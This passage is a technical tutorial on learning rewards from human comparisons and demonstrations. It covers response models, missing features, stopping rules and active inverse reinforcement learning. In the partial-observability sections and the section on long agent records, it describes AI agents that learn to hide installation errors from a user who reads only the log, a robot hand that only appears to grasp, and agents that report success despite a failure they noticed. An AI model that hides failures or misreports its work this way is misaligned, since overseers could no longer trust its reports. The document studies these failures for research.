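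To ask such questions, the learner has to show candidates that are not the best under any likely draw. The approach also relies on the expert disliking errors in both directions equally. An expert who would rather the robot stay too far away than come too close would choose 1.65 metres even if the ideal distance were slightly below the midpoint.

### Signs of the problem during questioning

The most direct sign that pairs are too alike is a rising share of ties or skipped pairs. The learner can check how much the features of the two trajectories differ in each of those pairs. If the features are nearly the same, the trajectories are probably too alike. If they differ clearly, the expert may like both equally, or the recording may not show the difference.

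Slow answers are another sign that a pair may be too alike. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. The evidence builds up at a rate proportional to the difference in value, so choices between options of similar value take longer. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) found this pattern in an experiment on altruistic choices, where people took longest when the model predicted they would be indifferent.

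In the simplest version of the drift-diffusion model, the choice probabilities have the Bradley-Terry form, and the average decision time for a reward gap g is proportional to

tanh(g/2) / (g/2)

For the three pairs in the passing example, this gives 48%, 92% and more than 99% of the longest average time. Decision times therefore rise early but differ little between a difficult pair and an impossible one. They also depend on clip length and how tired the expert is, so the learner should compare them with that expert's usual times.

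Repeating a few pairs later in the session also helps check whether the expert can tell them apart. If errors are independent, an expert who follows the Bradley-Terry model reverses their answer to the first passing pair 4% of the time, to the second 39% and to the third 49%. A reversal rate near 50% means the answers carry almost no information. People may also be inconsistent for other reasons. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), where 50 people rated an agent's play as it happened, nearly identical stretches of play at different times received very different ratings.

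The learner should swap the sides when it repeats a pair. An expert who picks the left recording both times has then chosen a different trajectory each time. If this happens often, the expert is probably choosing by position.

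## What a comparison of candidates cannot tell the learner

Even an expert who always picks the better of two candidates tells the learner only how the two rank. The expert's answer is the same whether the winner is excellent or barely tolerable.

### Better is not the same as good enough

Answers depend only on the gap between two rewards, so they can't show how high either reward is. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a general result by Skalse and colleagues. A learner that knew the exact choice probabilities for every pair of trajectories could work out each trajectory's total reward, except for an unknown constant added to them all. The constant doesn't change which trajectory is best, so it is harmless while the learner only has to choose among trajectories of the same kind.

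A comparison cannot show how much an outcome is worth if every candidate achieves it. In the delivery example, the food arrives in every candidate, so no answer could show how much the owner values its arrival. This matters once the robot has another option, such as not delivering at all. All the weights are negative, so even the better route has a reward of −4.4. A robot that stays at home covers no distance, has features of zero and earns a reward of 0. The learned reward therefore ranks staying at home above delivering, even though the owner wants the food.

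To learn whether the owner considers the detour worse than nothing, the learner can ask the owner to compare it with a candidate in which the robot stays at home. The learner also needs a feature that records whether the food arrived. A "both are unacceptable" button could provide the same information, but the learner would need a model of when an expert presses it.

### Faults that every candidate shares

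The reward model can leave out other things the expert cares about besides the arrival of the food. Suppose the owner also wants the robot to slow down beside a playground. The reward has no feature for speed, so the planner drives at full speed whatever weights the learner draws, and in both recordings the robot passes the children without slowing down. The owner notices but can only pick one of the two, and picking the one that avoids the grass gives the learner no information about speed.

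Asking the expert more questions doesn't reveal a feature missing from the reward model. The posterior narrows around the right grass weight, but the robot still drives too fast under the learned reward. Information gain doesn't detect the problem either, because it measures uncertainty only about the weights the model has.

A missing feature can do more damage when it differs between the candidates. Suppose the detour runs under the owner's bedroom window, and the noise lowers its reward by 2. To a grass-averse owner, the detour is now worth −6.4 and the shortcut still −5.2, so the owner picks the shortcut 77% of the time. The learner has no feature for noise, so it can only fit that answer using the features it has. One shortcut answer raises the probability of the grass-tolerant guess from 50% to 71%, and three in a row would raise it to 93%. The robot will then probably cross the lawns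 on the next map, even though the owner dislikes grass as much as before.

Asking which feature decided the choice, as Basu and colleagues did, helps only if the right feature is on the list. Otherwise, the owner needs another way to report the problem, such as the free-form comments that Shankar and colleagues collected.

### What the recording hides

Sometimes the learner has the right feature but the expert can't see it. In 2017 Amodei and colleagues described a simulated robot hand that was being trained to grasp an object using people's comparisons of short clips. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. The people judged what they saw correctly, but the clips didn't show them whether the hand was holding the object.

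Lang and colleagues turned this kind of failure into a theory. The expert sees a record o of what happened and forms a belief B(ξ | o) about which trajectory ξ produced it. The expert then compares the average rewards under that belief:

R_obs(o) = Σ_ξ B(ξ | o) R(ξ)

The expert's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with R_obs in place of R. A learner that assumes the expert saw everything therefore learns R_obs and trains its policy to look good in the record the expert sees.

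Their main example is a software agent that installs a graphics library for a user who reads only the log. The agent can suppress error messages. When the log is silent, the user can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never tried. Suppose the installation works half the time and is then worth 6. A failure is worth −4 if the error is shown and −6 if it is hidden, because a hidden fault is harder to repair. Leaving the computer alone is worth 0. If the user thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt, the averages are:

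| What the agent does | True value | Value as judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −3 |

The user's answers teach the agent to hide errors. With these numbers, they stop doing so only if the user believes that more than two-thirds of silent logs come from hidden failures. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of this example, the agent switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the threshold their calculation predicted.

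Deceptive inflation occurs when a policy looks better because the expert overestimates it more. Overjustification is the opposite fault, in which the agent gives up some true reward to stop the expert from underestimating it. In one example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a user who is too suspicious assumes that the agent skipped it. The agent therefore learns to print long logs that the user would rather not read.

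Lang and colleagues proved that when the same events always produce the same record, a policy that is best on the record but not in reality must show at least one of these faults, compared with a truly best policy that looks worse. Apparent value equals true value plus overestimation minus underestimation, so a policy that is worse but looks better must have more overestimation or less underestimation. In the table, hiding errors lowers true value by 1 but raises overestimation by 1.5.

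A learner that plans from posterior draws starts with no incentive to hide failures. But if its features can distinguish hidden failures from visible ones, each time the expert prefers a candidate with a hidden failure, rewards under which hiding failures scores well become more probable. The learner then draws those rewards more often when it plans new candidates.

Telling the learner what the expert can and can't see helps, though not always enough. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have suppressed an error, so the learner can work out only the average value of those two outcomes. In four small simulated cases, a learner that ignored the expert's limited view never found the best policy, while one that knew exactly what the expert believed found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because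 the expert's answers had left the reward ambiguous. They also proved that when no such ambiguity remains, a small mistake about the expert's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the learned reward.

In practice nobody can list an expert's beliefs about every possible trajectory. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) models beliefs about features instead. The expert adds up the value of each feature, weighted by how far they believe it is present. These beliefs can be wrong even when the expert has watched the whole trajectory, for example if they misjudge how close the robot came to a person.

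*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies the reverse case, in which the learner can't see the true state and has to infer it. It bounds the error in the learned reward by separate terms, one for the limited number of comparisons and another for the learner's faulty model of the hidden state. More comparisons shrink only the first term. Something similar should hold for hidden consequences. A thousand clips of the robot hand from the same camera would have repeated the mistake, but a second camera might have exposed it.

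### When people judge by a different standard

An expert may see everything that matters and still not judge by the reward the researchers had in mind. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *Residual Reward Models*, which tests a method that starts from a rough hand-written reward and learns a correction from comparisons. Five volunteers compared side-by-side clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. Each clip's total reward appeared above it, for the volunteers to consult when in doubt.

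Cao and colleagues give an example of a pair in which the clip with the higher total looks clumsy or indirect. In such comparisons, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total, even though they could read the numbers. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

Calling these answers mistakes would be odd, because the benchmark's reward for this task has no term for smooth or direct movement, which the volunteers apparently cared about. It measures how close the gripper is to the handle and how far the window has moved. The answers were still useful. With only 400 comparisons, the method learned to open the window faster than a standard method given the same amount of feedback. Other studies that measured people's accuracy against a benchmark's reward may likewise have counted some sensible preferences as errors.

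In the usual model, people compare clips by adding up the reward in each one. They may instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best that was possible from its starting point, as in the regret model. For example, one clip might show a robot dawdling beside its goal, and another a robot driving quickly towards the goal from far away. The first may contain more reward, but many people would say that the second robot did better.

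*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites Knox and colleagues' finding that answers of this kind also identify the reward better. The choice of model matters most for short clips cut from longer runs. If both candidates start from the same state and run to the end, the best possible result is the same for both, so the two models rank them alike.

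### Features the expert overlooks

The response model also assumes that the expert weighs every feature at once. Someone watching a robot carry coffee may be looking at the cup and not notice how close the arm comes to a laptop. The learner would then take the answer as evidence that the distance to the laptop hardly matters.

Merker and colleagues give each feature an attention value β_l that can change from one query to the next:

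P(expert picks A | w) = exp(Σ_l β_l w_l Φ_l(A)) / [exp(Σ_l β_l w_l Φ_l(A)) + exp(Σ_l β_l w_l Φ_l(B))]

If β_l is 0, feature l has no effect on the answer. The robot asks the expert to concentrate on the features it is unsure about and sets β_l to 0 for all the others, without trying to measure the expert's attention. A pair of trajectories that is identical on the chosen features then gives no information, however much the two differ elsewhere.

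To decide what to name, the robot uses demonstrations to sort the features into three groups. It keeps what it learned about features the person demonstrated consistently. For features the person neglected, it discards what it learned and starts from a flat prior. For features that a language model classifies as irrelevant to the task, it assumes weights near zero. Selecting pairs by information gain then favours those that differ on the neglected features.

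In simulation, the corrected prior helped even without the instruction to concentrate. Merker and colleagues scored each method by the true reward of the 20 trajectories it rated highest. Averaged over 20 combinations of task and features neglected in the demonstrations, the corrected prior beat standard preference learning by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest lead was 30.8%, after four queries, in a task where the neglected features were the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at them.

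Directing attention had a drawback. In the lawn example, an owner who considers only the grass picks the detour 88% of the time if grass-averse and 52% if grass-tolerant. The learner can infer from the answer whether grass is bad, but no longer whether it is bad enough to justify a longer route, because the owner has been asked to ignore the length. In the simulations with one neglected feature, learners that used such instructions did well at first and then got worse. Without the corrected prior, learners that used instructions did worse than the standard method in all four settings.

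Twelve people then tried the method on the coffee task with the corrected prior, the instruction, both, or neither. In each condition, they answered ten queries for each of two neglected features. The prior and the instruction each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest (p = 0.002). Simulated experts attend perfectly to every feature unless programmed otherwise, so the instruction can help them less than it helps people. That may be why the instruction looked better in the study than in the simulations, although ten queries may also have been too few for the later decline to appear.

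Participants found the queries easier with the instruction, understood their purpose better and reported a lower workload. But they didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four versions showed no clear favourite. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance all the features. The researchers had told participants what to want and had told the robot which feature was neglected, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot directs attention to the wrong feature.

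### What the candidates tell the expert

Each pair also gives the expert an impression of what the robot has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned to stack dishes but doesn't know how high to carry them. The most informative pair might show the arm staying low and stacking the dishes in one movement, and staying high without stacking them in the other. From the expert's answer, the robot learns how high to carry the dishes, but the expert concludes that it still hasn't learned to stack them.

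The robot computes the mean and standard deviation of every feature across the best trajectories for its posterior draws. These numbers, z*, summarise what the robot would do and where it is unsure. In a simple model of the person, they are assumed to infer z* from the mean and spread of the features in the last few questions. In two surveys of 50 people each, participants watched questions chosen to reveal z*. In the first survey, they could tell which preferences the robot was unsure of (p < 0.001). In the second, it made no significant difference whether a question revealed one preference or all of them.

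The robot learns very little from questions chosen only to show the person what it is unsure about. For example, the arm might start low and end high in one trajectory and do the opposite in the other. The person can see that the robot is unsure about height, but the average height is the same in both, so the choice between them gives the robot no information. In simulation, robots that asked only revealing questions learned about as slowly as robots that asked random ones. The questions that were most informative for the robot revealed no more to the simulated person than random questions did.

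Habibian and colleagues therefore choose the question that maximises

information gain + λ × (the person's belief in z*)

With λ = 1, the robot learned about as fast as with information gain alone and kept the simulated person well informed. Larger values of λ slowed learning. As the person answers questions, the robot has less left to learn, so the second term gradually has more influence on which questions it asks, and the questions become more like what the robot plans to do.

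Ten people then taught a Fetch arm three tasks, answering eight questions with each method. They found the combined questions easier, more revealing and better focused than the purely informative ones (p < 0.01 for each). Their judgments of how well the robot had learned did not differ significantly between the two methods. Some were confused when one candidate got the height right and the other got the stacking right.

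A second study, with ten new people, is relevant to the problem of missing features. The researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 combined questions, participants recognised that the robot had learned the right shelf and position but not the right cup. After 12 purely informative questions, they were unsure about all three. In a stacking task, the robot was usually ready after two to four questions. People who saw combined questions let it start work after about six. Those who saw informative questions never trusted it and answered all 12.

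So an expert can notice a failure that their answers can't correct. But the robot in that study had a feature for the cup and kept showing different cups. In the playground example, the speed is the same in every candidate. By the same reasoning, an owner would conclude that the robot is sure about its speed, and might assume it has a good reason.

### Long records of software agents

All these problems get worse when a software agent produces the trajectory, which then consists of messages, calls to tools such as search engines or databases, and the results of those calls. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of such trajectories. They have up to 64 turns, and the longest has nearly 30,000 tokens (word fragments), far too many to take in at a glance.

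Two people independently judged 291 of the pairs. Wang and colleagues report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Type of task | Pairs judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 0.86 |
| Handling requests that no tool can help with | 80 | 0.81 |
| Recovering from errors | 80 | 0.75 |
| Complex planning | 80 | 0.71 |

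If each answer was equally common, these values mean the two people agreed on 93% of the refusal pairs and about 86% of the planning pairs. That is encouraging, but the pairs had been strictly filtered. Several AI judges had scored every record, and the researchers had discarded cases that remained ambiguous and pairs whose ranking a second check did not confirm. The two people also followed a written rubric for each type of task. The audit therefore shows that people can apply given standards consistently to fairly clear cases, but not how well they would agree on unfiltered pairs or whether the rubric covers what a particular user wants.

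Automatic judges did much worse. The best chose the better record about 70% of the time on average, and several fell below chance when the two records together exceeded 32,000 tokens. The judges included GPT-5 and other models that newer ones have since overtaken. Some judges rewarded an agent for completing the original plan after the user had changed the request. Others preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that simply answered, and some overlooked a safety violation at the end of a long, otherwise helpful exchange.

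A summary would be quicker to judge, but it can hide what went wrong. In *DecepEval* (2026), agents under pressure to report success sometimes recognised during a task that a step had failed, then reported a conclusion that contradicted this. Someone who reads only the final report can mistake partial progress for a finished job. Showing the whole record doesn't guarantee a better judgement either. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) points out that evaluators may lack the time or capacity to assess all of it, and applies the reasoning of Lang and colleagues to the parts evaluators miss. An error late in a long log is effectively hidden from an evaluator who stops reading before reaching it.

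## Checking what was learned, and when to stop or ask for a demonstration

When the posterior is narrow, few reward parameters still fit the expert's answers, but the robot may not do what the expert wants. The posterior can narrow around the wrong reward if a feature is missing or a consequence is hidden. To test the learned reward, the learner needs answers it hasn't learned from, and the expert needs to see the behaviour that the reward produces.

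### Predicting answers the learner hasn't seen

The easiest test is to hold out some comparisons from training and check how well the learner predicts them. The held-out pairs should come from the settings where the robot will work, and they should be chosen at random. A selection rule tends to pick pairs whose answers the learner can't predict, so even a good learner would score badly on them. Small tests are imprecise. If the learner's true accuracy is 80%, a test on 20 pairs can easily give 70% or 90%.

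No learner can predict an inconsistent expert perfectly, but repeating some pairs lets us estimate the highest accuracy a learner could reach. If the expert gives the same answer both times on 82% of repeated pairs and the errors are independent, the expert picks the preferred option about 90% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). A learner that already predicts 88% of that expert's answers can therefore improve by only about two percentage points.

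Calibration also tests the learner's probabilities, and a failure can suggest how to correct them. If the learner gives one option in each of a group of pairs an 83% chance of being picked, the expert might pick those options only 69% of the time. In the lawn example, doubling every weight raised 69% to 83%, so here the learner should halve the reliability β it assumes. This correction needs many answers, because in a group of 20 pairs the two rates predict about 17 and 14 picks, and chance alone can easily shift the count by two.

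### Accurate predictions, useless behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that a reward can pass this test and still produce a robot that fails. They trained reward networks on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot tasks, then trained policies on the learned rewards and, for comparison, on the true ones:

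| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the recorded runs of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The two agree in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon behind the patient's head. The test comparisons came from the same kind of runs as the training comparisons, so they couldn't reveal the mistake.

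In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles. Across their experiments, though, better prediction on unseen comparisons sometimes accompanied worse behaviour.

A learner that plans a candidate trajectory for each reward it draws has some protection, because the expert may see the spoon go behind the head and reject that candidate. Tien and colleagues likewise recommend asking for feedback repeatedly during learning. The learner should also plan a trajectory for its final reward estimate, and the expert should compare it with the best earlier candidate.

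If the expert prefers the earlier candidate, either the reward or the planner may be at fault. The learner can tell which by scoring both candidates under the learned reward. If the earlier candidate scores higher, the planner failed to find the higher-scoring behaviour. If the new candidate scores higher, the reward is wrong. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave the bad policy 277 points and the good one 124, so more training would not have helped.

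### Close weights or good behaviour

In simulations, researchers often measure success by how close the learned weights are to the true ones. Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so this measure needs a simulated expert or a study that tells participants what to prefer. Closeness also doesn't reliably predict whether the learned weights will produce the best route. The grass-averse and grass-tolerant weights are close together but favour opposite routes, while the mobile robot in Wilde and colleagues' experiments found the best path without learning its 19 weights well.

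Judging behaviour avoids these problems, but good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. In the study where 15 people trained a Fetch arm, Bıyık and colleagues tested the learned rewards in two new arrangements of the workspace. In the one where the obstacle was closer to the robot than during training, robots trained on demonstrations alone failed to reach for the goal. Their rewards put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, which a test in the original arrangement might not have revealed.

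Participants watched three runs from each system on the real arm. They compared the two systems and rated each on whether the robot had done what they wanted. A final check should include such a rating, since the better of two systems may still be unacceptable.

Weights are still the better measure when the robot will face many unknown tasks. If the tasks are known, measuring regret on a sample of them makes more sense. Ellis and colleagues add that high regret can come from the policy training instead of the reward, which is one reason to compare reward functions directly as well.

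### Stopping when questions cost more than they are worth

Bıyık and colleagues give each question Q a cost c(Q), in the same units as information gain, and choose the question that maximises

I(w; q | Q) − c(Q)

The learner stops when this value is negative for every available question. In the example with three delivery routes, suppose the value of a question is the information it gains minus 0.15 bits. Comparing A with C gains 0.49 bits, so the learner asks. If the owner picks A, no remaining comparison would gain more than 0.10 bits, and the learner stops.

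The proof considers a learner that carries on when every question is worth less than its cost. The total information from a series of questions is the sum of what each adds given the earlier answers. On average, earlier answers can only reduce what a later question adds, because the answers partly repeat each other. Each question therefore adds no more than it would if the learner asked it now, which is less than its cost, so the whole series is worth less than its total cost. Conversely, if some question is worth at least its cost, asking it does no harm on average.

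This argument applies to a series of questions fixed in advance, but a real learner can choose each question, or stop, after seeing the previous answer. Suppose ten rewards are equally likely, the expert never errs, and each pair in the pool tests only one of the ten. The first question gains 0.47 bits, so if each question carries a penalty of 0.48 bits, the rule stops immediately. A learner that continued until it found the right reward would ask 5.4 questions on average, gaining 3.3 bits against a total penalty of 2.6. The rule is a reasonable default, but it can stop too early.

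Someone also has to set the cost of an expert's time in bits. Bıyık and colleagues did this using 100 simulated experts whose true weights they knew. For each expert, they found the cost that would have ended the questioning once the estimated weights had stopped improving, then used the average for 100 new simulated experts. In all four tasks, the rule stopped the questioning close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. This tuning requires known rewards, which aren't available when a robot learns a new task from a human expert.

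The stopping rule also depends on the response model. In the lawn example, the question is worth about 0.15 bits with the unscaled weights. If the learner scales the weights to length 1 without adjusting β to compensate, the same question appears worth only 0.006 bits, and the learner may stop before asking anything. A learner that overestimates the expert's reliability can also stop too soon, because its posterior narrows too quickly. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person.

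### Stopping when the behaviour is good enough

A question can provide information about the reward without any prospect of changing what the robot does. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore base their stopping test on regret. For each posterior draw R, the learner calculates how far its current policy π falls short:

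regret(π, R) = (V*(R) − V^π(R)) / (V*(R) − V^rand(R))

V is the expected total reward of a policy, calculated for the best policy, the current policy and a policy that acts at random. A regret of 0 means the current policy is as good as the best one, and a regret of 1 means it is no better than acting at random. The user sets a limit, such as 0.1, and a confidence level, such as 95%. The learner sorts the regrets and stops when the 95th percentile is below the limit. Because the number of draws is finite, it uses a slightly worse value than the percentile itself. With 100 draws, it uses the second-worst regret instead of the sixth-worst.

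After the owner picks A over C, route A has a 77% chance of being the best route, a 21% chance of costing 0.5 more than the best, and a 2% chance of costing 3 more. An owner who accepts an extra cost of 0.5 can stop there with 98% confidence.

Trinh and colleagues tested the bound on small grids with four features. After five or six demonstrations, the bound was close to zero, and in almost all the grids it was at least as high as the true regret. The calculation needs only posterior draws, so it should work equally well after comparisons instead of demonstrations.

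They also describe two simpler tests. One is to stop when the policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations, and the other is to stop when it correctly predicts held-out demonstrations. An unchanged policy is weak evidence, because the last few demonstrations may have repeated one another.

The regret bound covers only rewards that are possible under the learner's posterior. If none of the sampled rewards penalises speed near a playground, the bound can reach zero while the robot still drives past children too fast.

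### When a demonstration is the better question

If the regret bound stays high but no pair in the pool offers much information, more comparisons from that pool will not help much. A demonstration may help, because it isn't limited to the learner's own candidates. It is also useful when every candidate fails at the task or shares the same fault. If the owner steers the robot slowly past the playground, the recording contains behaviour that no candidate showed. A learner without a feature for speed still can't use that behaviour, but an engineer who watches the recording may notice that the feature is missing.

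A demonstration can be less informative than a comparison, even from someone who can give a good one. With the three delivery routes, demonstrating amounts to choosing one of the three. Under the softmax model, that choice provides 0.40 bits, less than the 0.49 bits from comparing A with C, because the middle option B makes the choice less clear. Demonstrations are more informative when there are many possible trajectories.

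Bıyık and colleagues call their method of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons DemPref. The learner turns the demonstrations into a starting belief:

b₀(w) ∝ p(w) × exp(β_D w · Σ Φ(ξ_D))

The sum is over the features of all the demonstrations ξ_D. β_D sets how much the learner trusts them, and was only 0.02 in most of the experiments. The learner then asks comparison questions and applies Bayes' rule as usual.

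The formula omits the term comparing each demonstration with everything else the person could have done. Leaving it out avoids a sum over all possible trajectories but can lose information. In the lawn example, the detour has a reward of −4.4 under both the grass-averse and the grass-tolerant weights, since it doesn't touch the grass. If the owner demonstrates the detour, the formula leaves the two sets of weights equally likely. Including the rejected shortcut in the calculation would make the grass-averse weights more likely.

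A demonstration and a fixed set of questions give the same total information in either order, so the proof that demonstrations should come first depends on the learner choosing better questions after seeing a demonstration. This advantage is certain for a single question, but for several, Bıyık and colleagues assume that choosing the best question each time also produces the better series, which isn't guaranteed.

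In four simulated tasks with 100 random rewards each, one learner saw a demonstration and then asked 15 questions, another asked the questions first, and a third had no demonstration. The learner without a demonstration did clearly worse, especially in the first few questions. Starting with the demonstration was consistently better than adding it afterwards, but only slightly, so having a demonstration mattered much more than when the learner used it. But the demonstration was the best trajectory in the pool for that simulated expert, which few people could match.

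### Choosing where the demonstration starts

Active inverse reinforcement learning applies the idea of choosing questions to demonstrations. To find the most informative starting state s, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulate demonstrations under rewards drawn from the posterior. They compare the probability of each trajectory τ under its own reward r with its average probability over all the draws, and average the logarithm of that ratio:

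gain(s) ≈ average of [log p(τ | r, s) − log p(τ | s)]

The learner calculates the information gain from a demonstration with the same formula it uses for comparisons, replacing the expert's choice with a whole trajectory. It then asks for a demonstration from the state where the information gain is highest. Simulating more trajectories from the most promising states took about half as much computing as treating all states equally, for the same results.

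In these tests, a whole demonstration taught the learner more than a single action did. But demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps, and the same number of separately chosen actions taught it more than a demonstration did. The better choice depends on which is easier for the person. For example, a driver would probably rather drive for a minute than label a series of unrelated moments.

#### Stuck in the jail

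Bajgar and colleagues found that an earlier rule by Kweon and colleagues can prevent learning altogether. The rule requests demonstrations from the starting state where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. The test grid had a "jail" square that the agent could never leave. All five actions there had the same result, so the simulated expert chose among them at random. This made its actions as unpredictable as possible, so the learner asked for every demonstration from the jail and learned nothing.

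Volume removal has the same flaw when it selects two identical recordings. Both rules measure the learner's uncertainty about the expert's response without subtracting the part that comes from the expert's randomness. In the jail, all of the uncertainty comes from that randomness. Information gain subtracts it, so the square scores zero.

#### PAC-EIG and its guarantee

Bajgar and colleagues propose two rules for choosing which demonstration to request. Reward-EIG picks the one expected to reveal most about the reward, and PAC-EIG the one expected to reveal most about mistakes in the learner's policy. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that regret stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

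For every state s and alternative action a, PAC-EIG considers how much better a would be than the action the policy π takes:

max{0, Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π(s))}

Q* is the total reward from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards. The rule classifies this loss as zero, smaller than ε(1 − γ), or at least that large, then chooses the start expected to reveal most about these categories. Once one action is known to be worse than another, the rule gains nothing from measuring exactly how much worse, whereas Reward-EIG may keep requesting demonstrations to measure it.

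The guarantee says that while no policy meets the PAC standard, there is always a state where a demonstration provides an expected gain of at least

δ (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4A²(A − 1)³S)

where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. The reason is that some state must have a real chance of a serious mistake. An expert would act differently there if the policy were wrong, so watching the expert is informative. The learner starts with a limited amount of uncertainty and removes at least this much per demonstration, so it must eventually reach the standard.

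The limit on the number of demonstrations is far too loose for planning. For a grid of 100 squares with the settings from the experiments and δ = 0.1, it is about nine trillion. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that it is tight. The guarantee does establish that the learner can't get stuck in a place like the jail, assuming that the expert follows the softmax model and the learner knows β.

#### Results on the grids

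Bajgar and colleagues ran each test on 16 random grids with simulated experts:

- **The jail grid.** Reward-EIG and the regret-based rule learned an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in every run. The earlier rule never left the jail.
- **A 10 × 10 grid with two possible starts.** A version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the robot visits often reached zero regret within 50 single-action queries. Plain PAC-EIG did only about as well as Reward-EIG, so the weighting made the difference.
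- **An 8 × 8 grid where the robot could start anywhere.** Reward-EIG and the regret-based rules did about equally well, and an older rule that picks the start with the highest plausible regret roughly matched them.

Progress in learning the reward therefore did not always match progress in learning good behaviour when the robot used only a small part of its world. When it could start anywhere, a learner that improved at one also improved at the other. None of the experiments involved a person, and all the worlds were small enough for the learner to list every state. Sampling the posterior still took up to five minutes per query on the largest grid, which is a long wait for a human expert.

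### Faults and remedies

The table lists the main faults, the signs of each and a first remedy. Several faults have similar signs, so it helps to check the recordings and repeat some pairs before changing the reward model.

| Fault | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Draws too similar | Confident predictions often turn out wrong | Run the sampler longer, or use more varied starting points |
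| Wrong assumed reliability | Options given an 80% chance win far more or less often | Estimate β again from the answers |
| Pairs too alike | Many ties, and reversed answers on repeated pairs | Show larger differences or a clearer recording |
| Missing feature | The posterior narrows, but the expert still dislikes the behaviour | Ask for comments or a demonstration, then add the feature |
| Wrong reward outside the recorded behaviour | The new run scores higher than one the expert prefers | Add that comparison and plan new candidates |
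| Weak planner | A run the expert prefers also scores higher under the learned reward | Improve the planning and keep the reward |
| Too few settings | Good behaviour fails when the surroundings change | Ask questions in new surroundings |
| Stopped too early | The regret bound is still above the limit | Ask more, or request a demonstration from an informative start |
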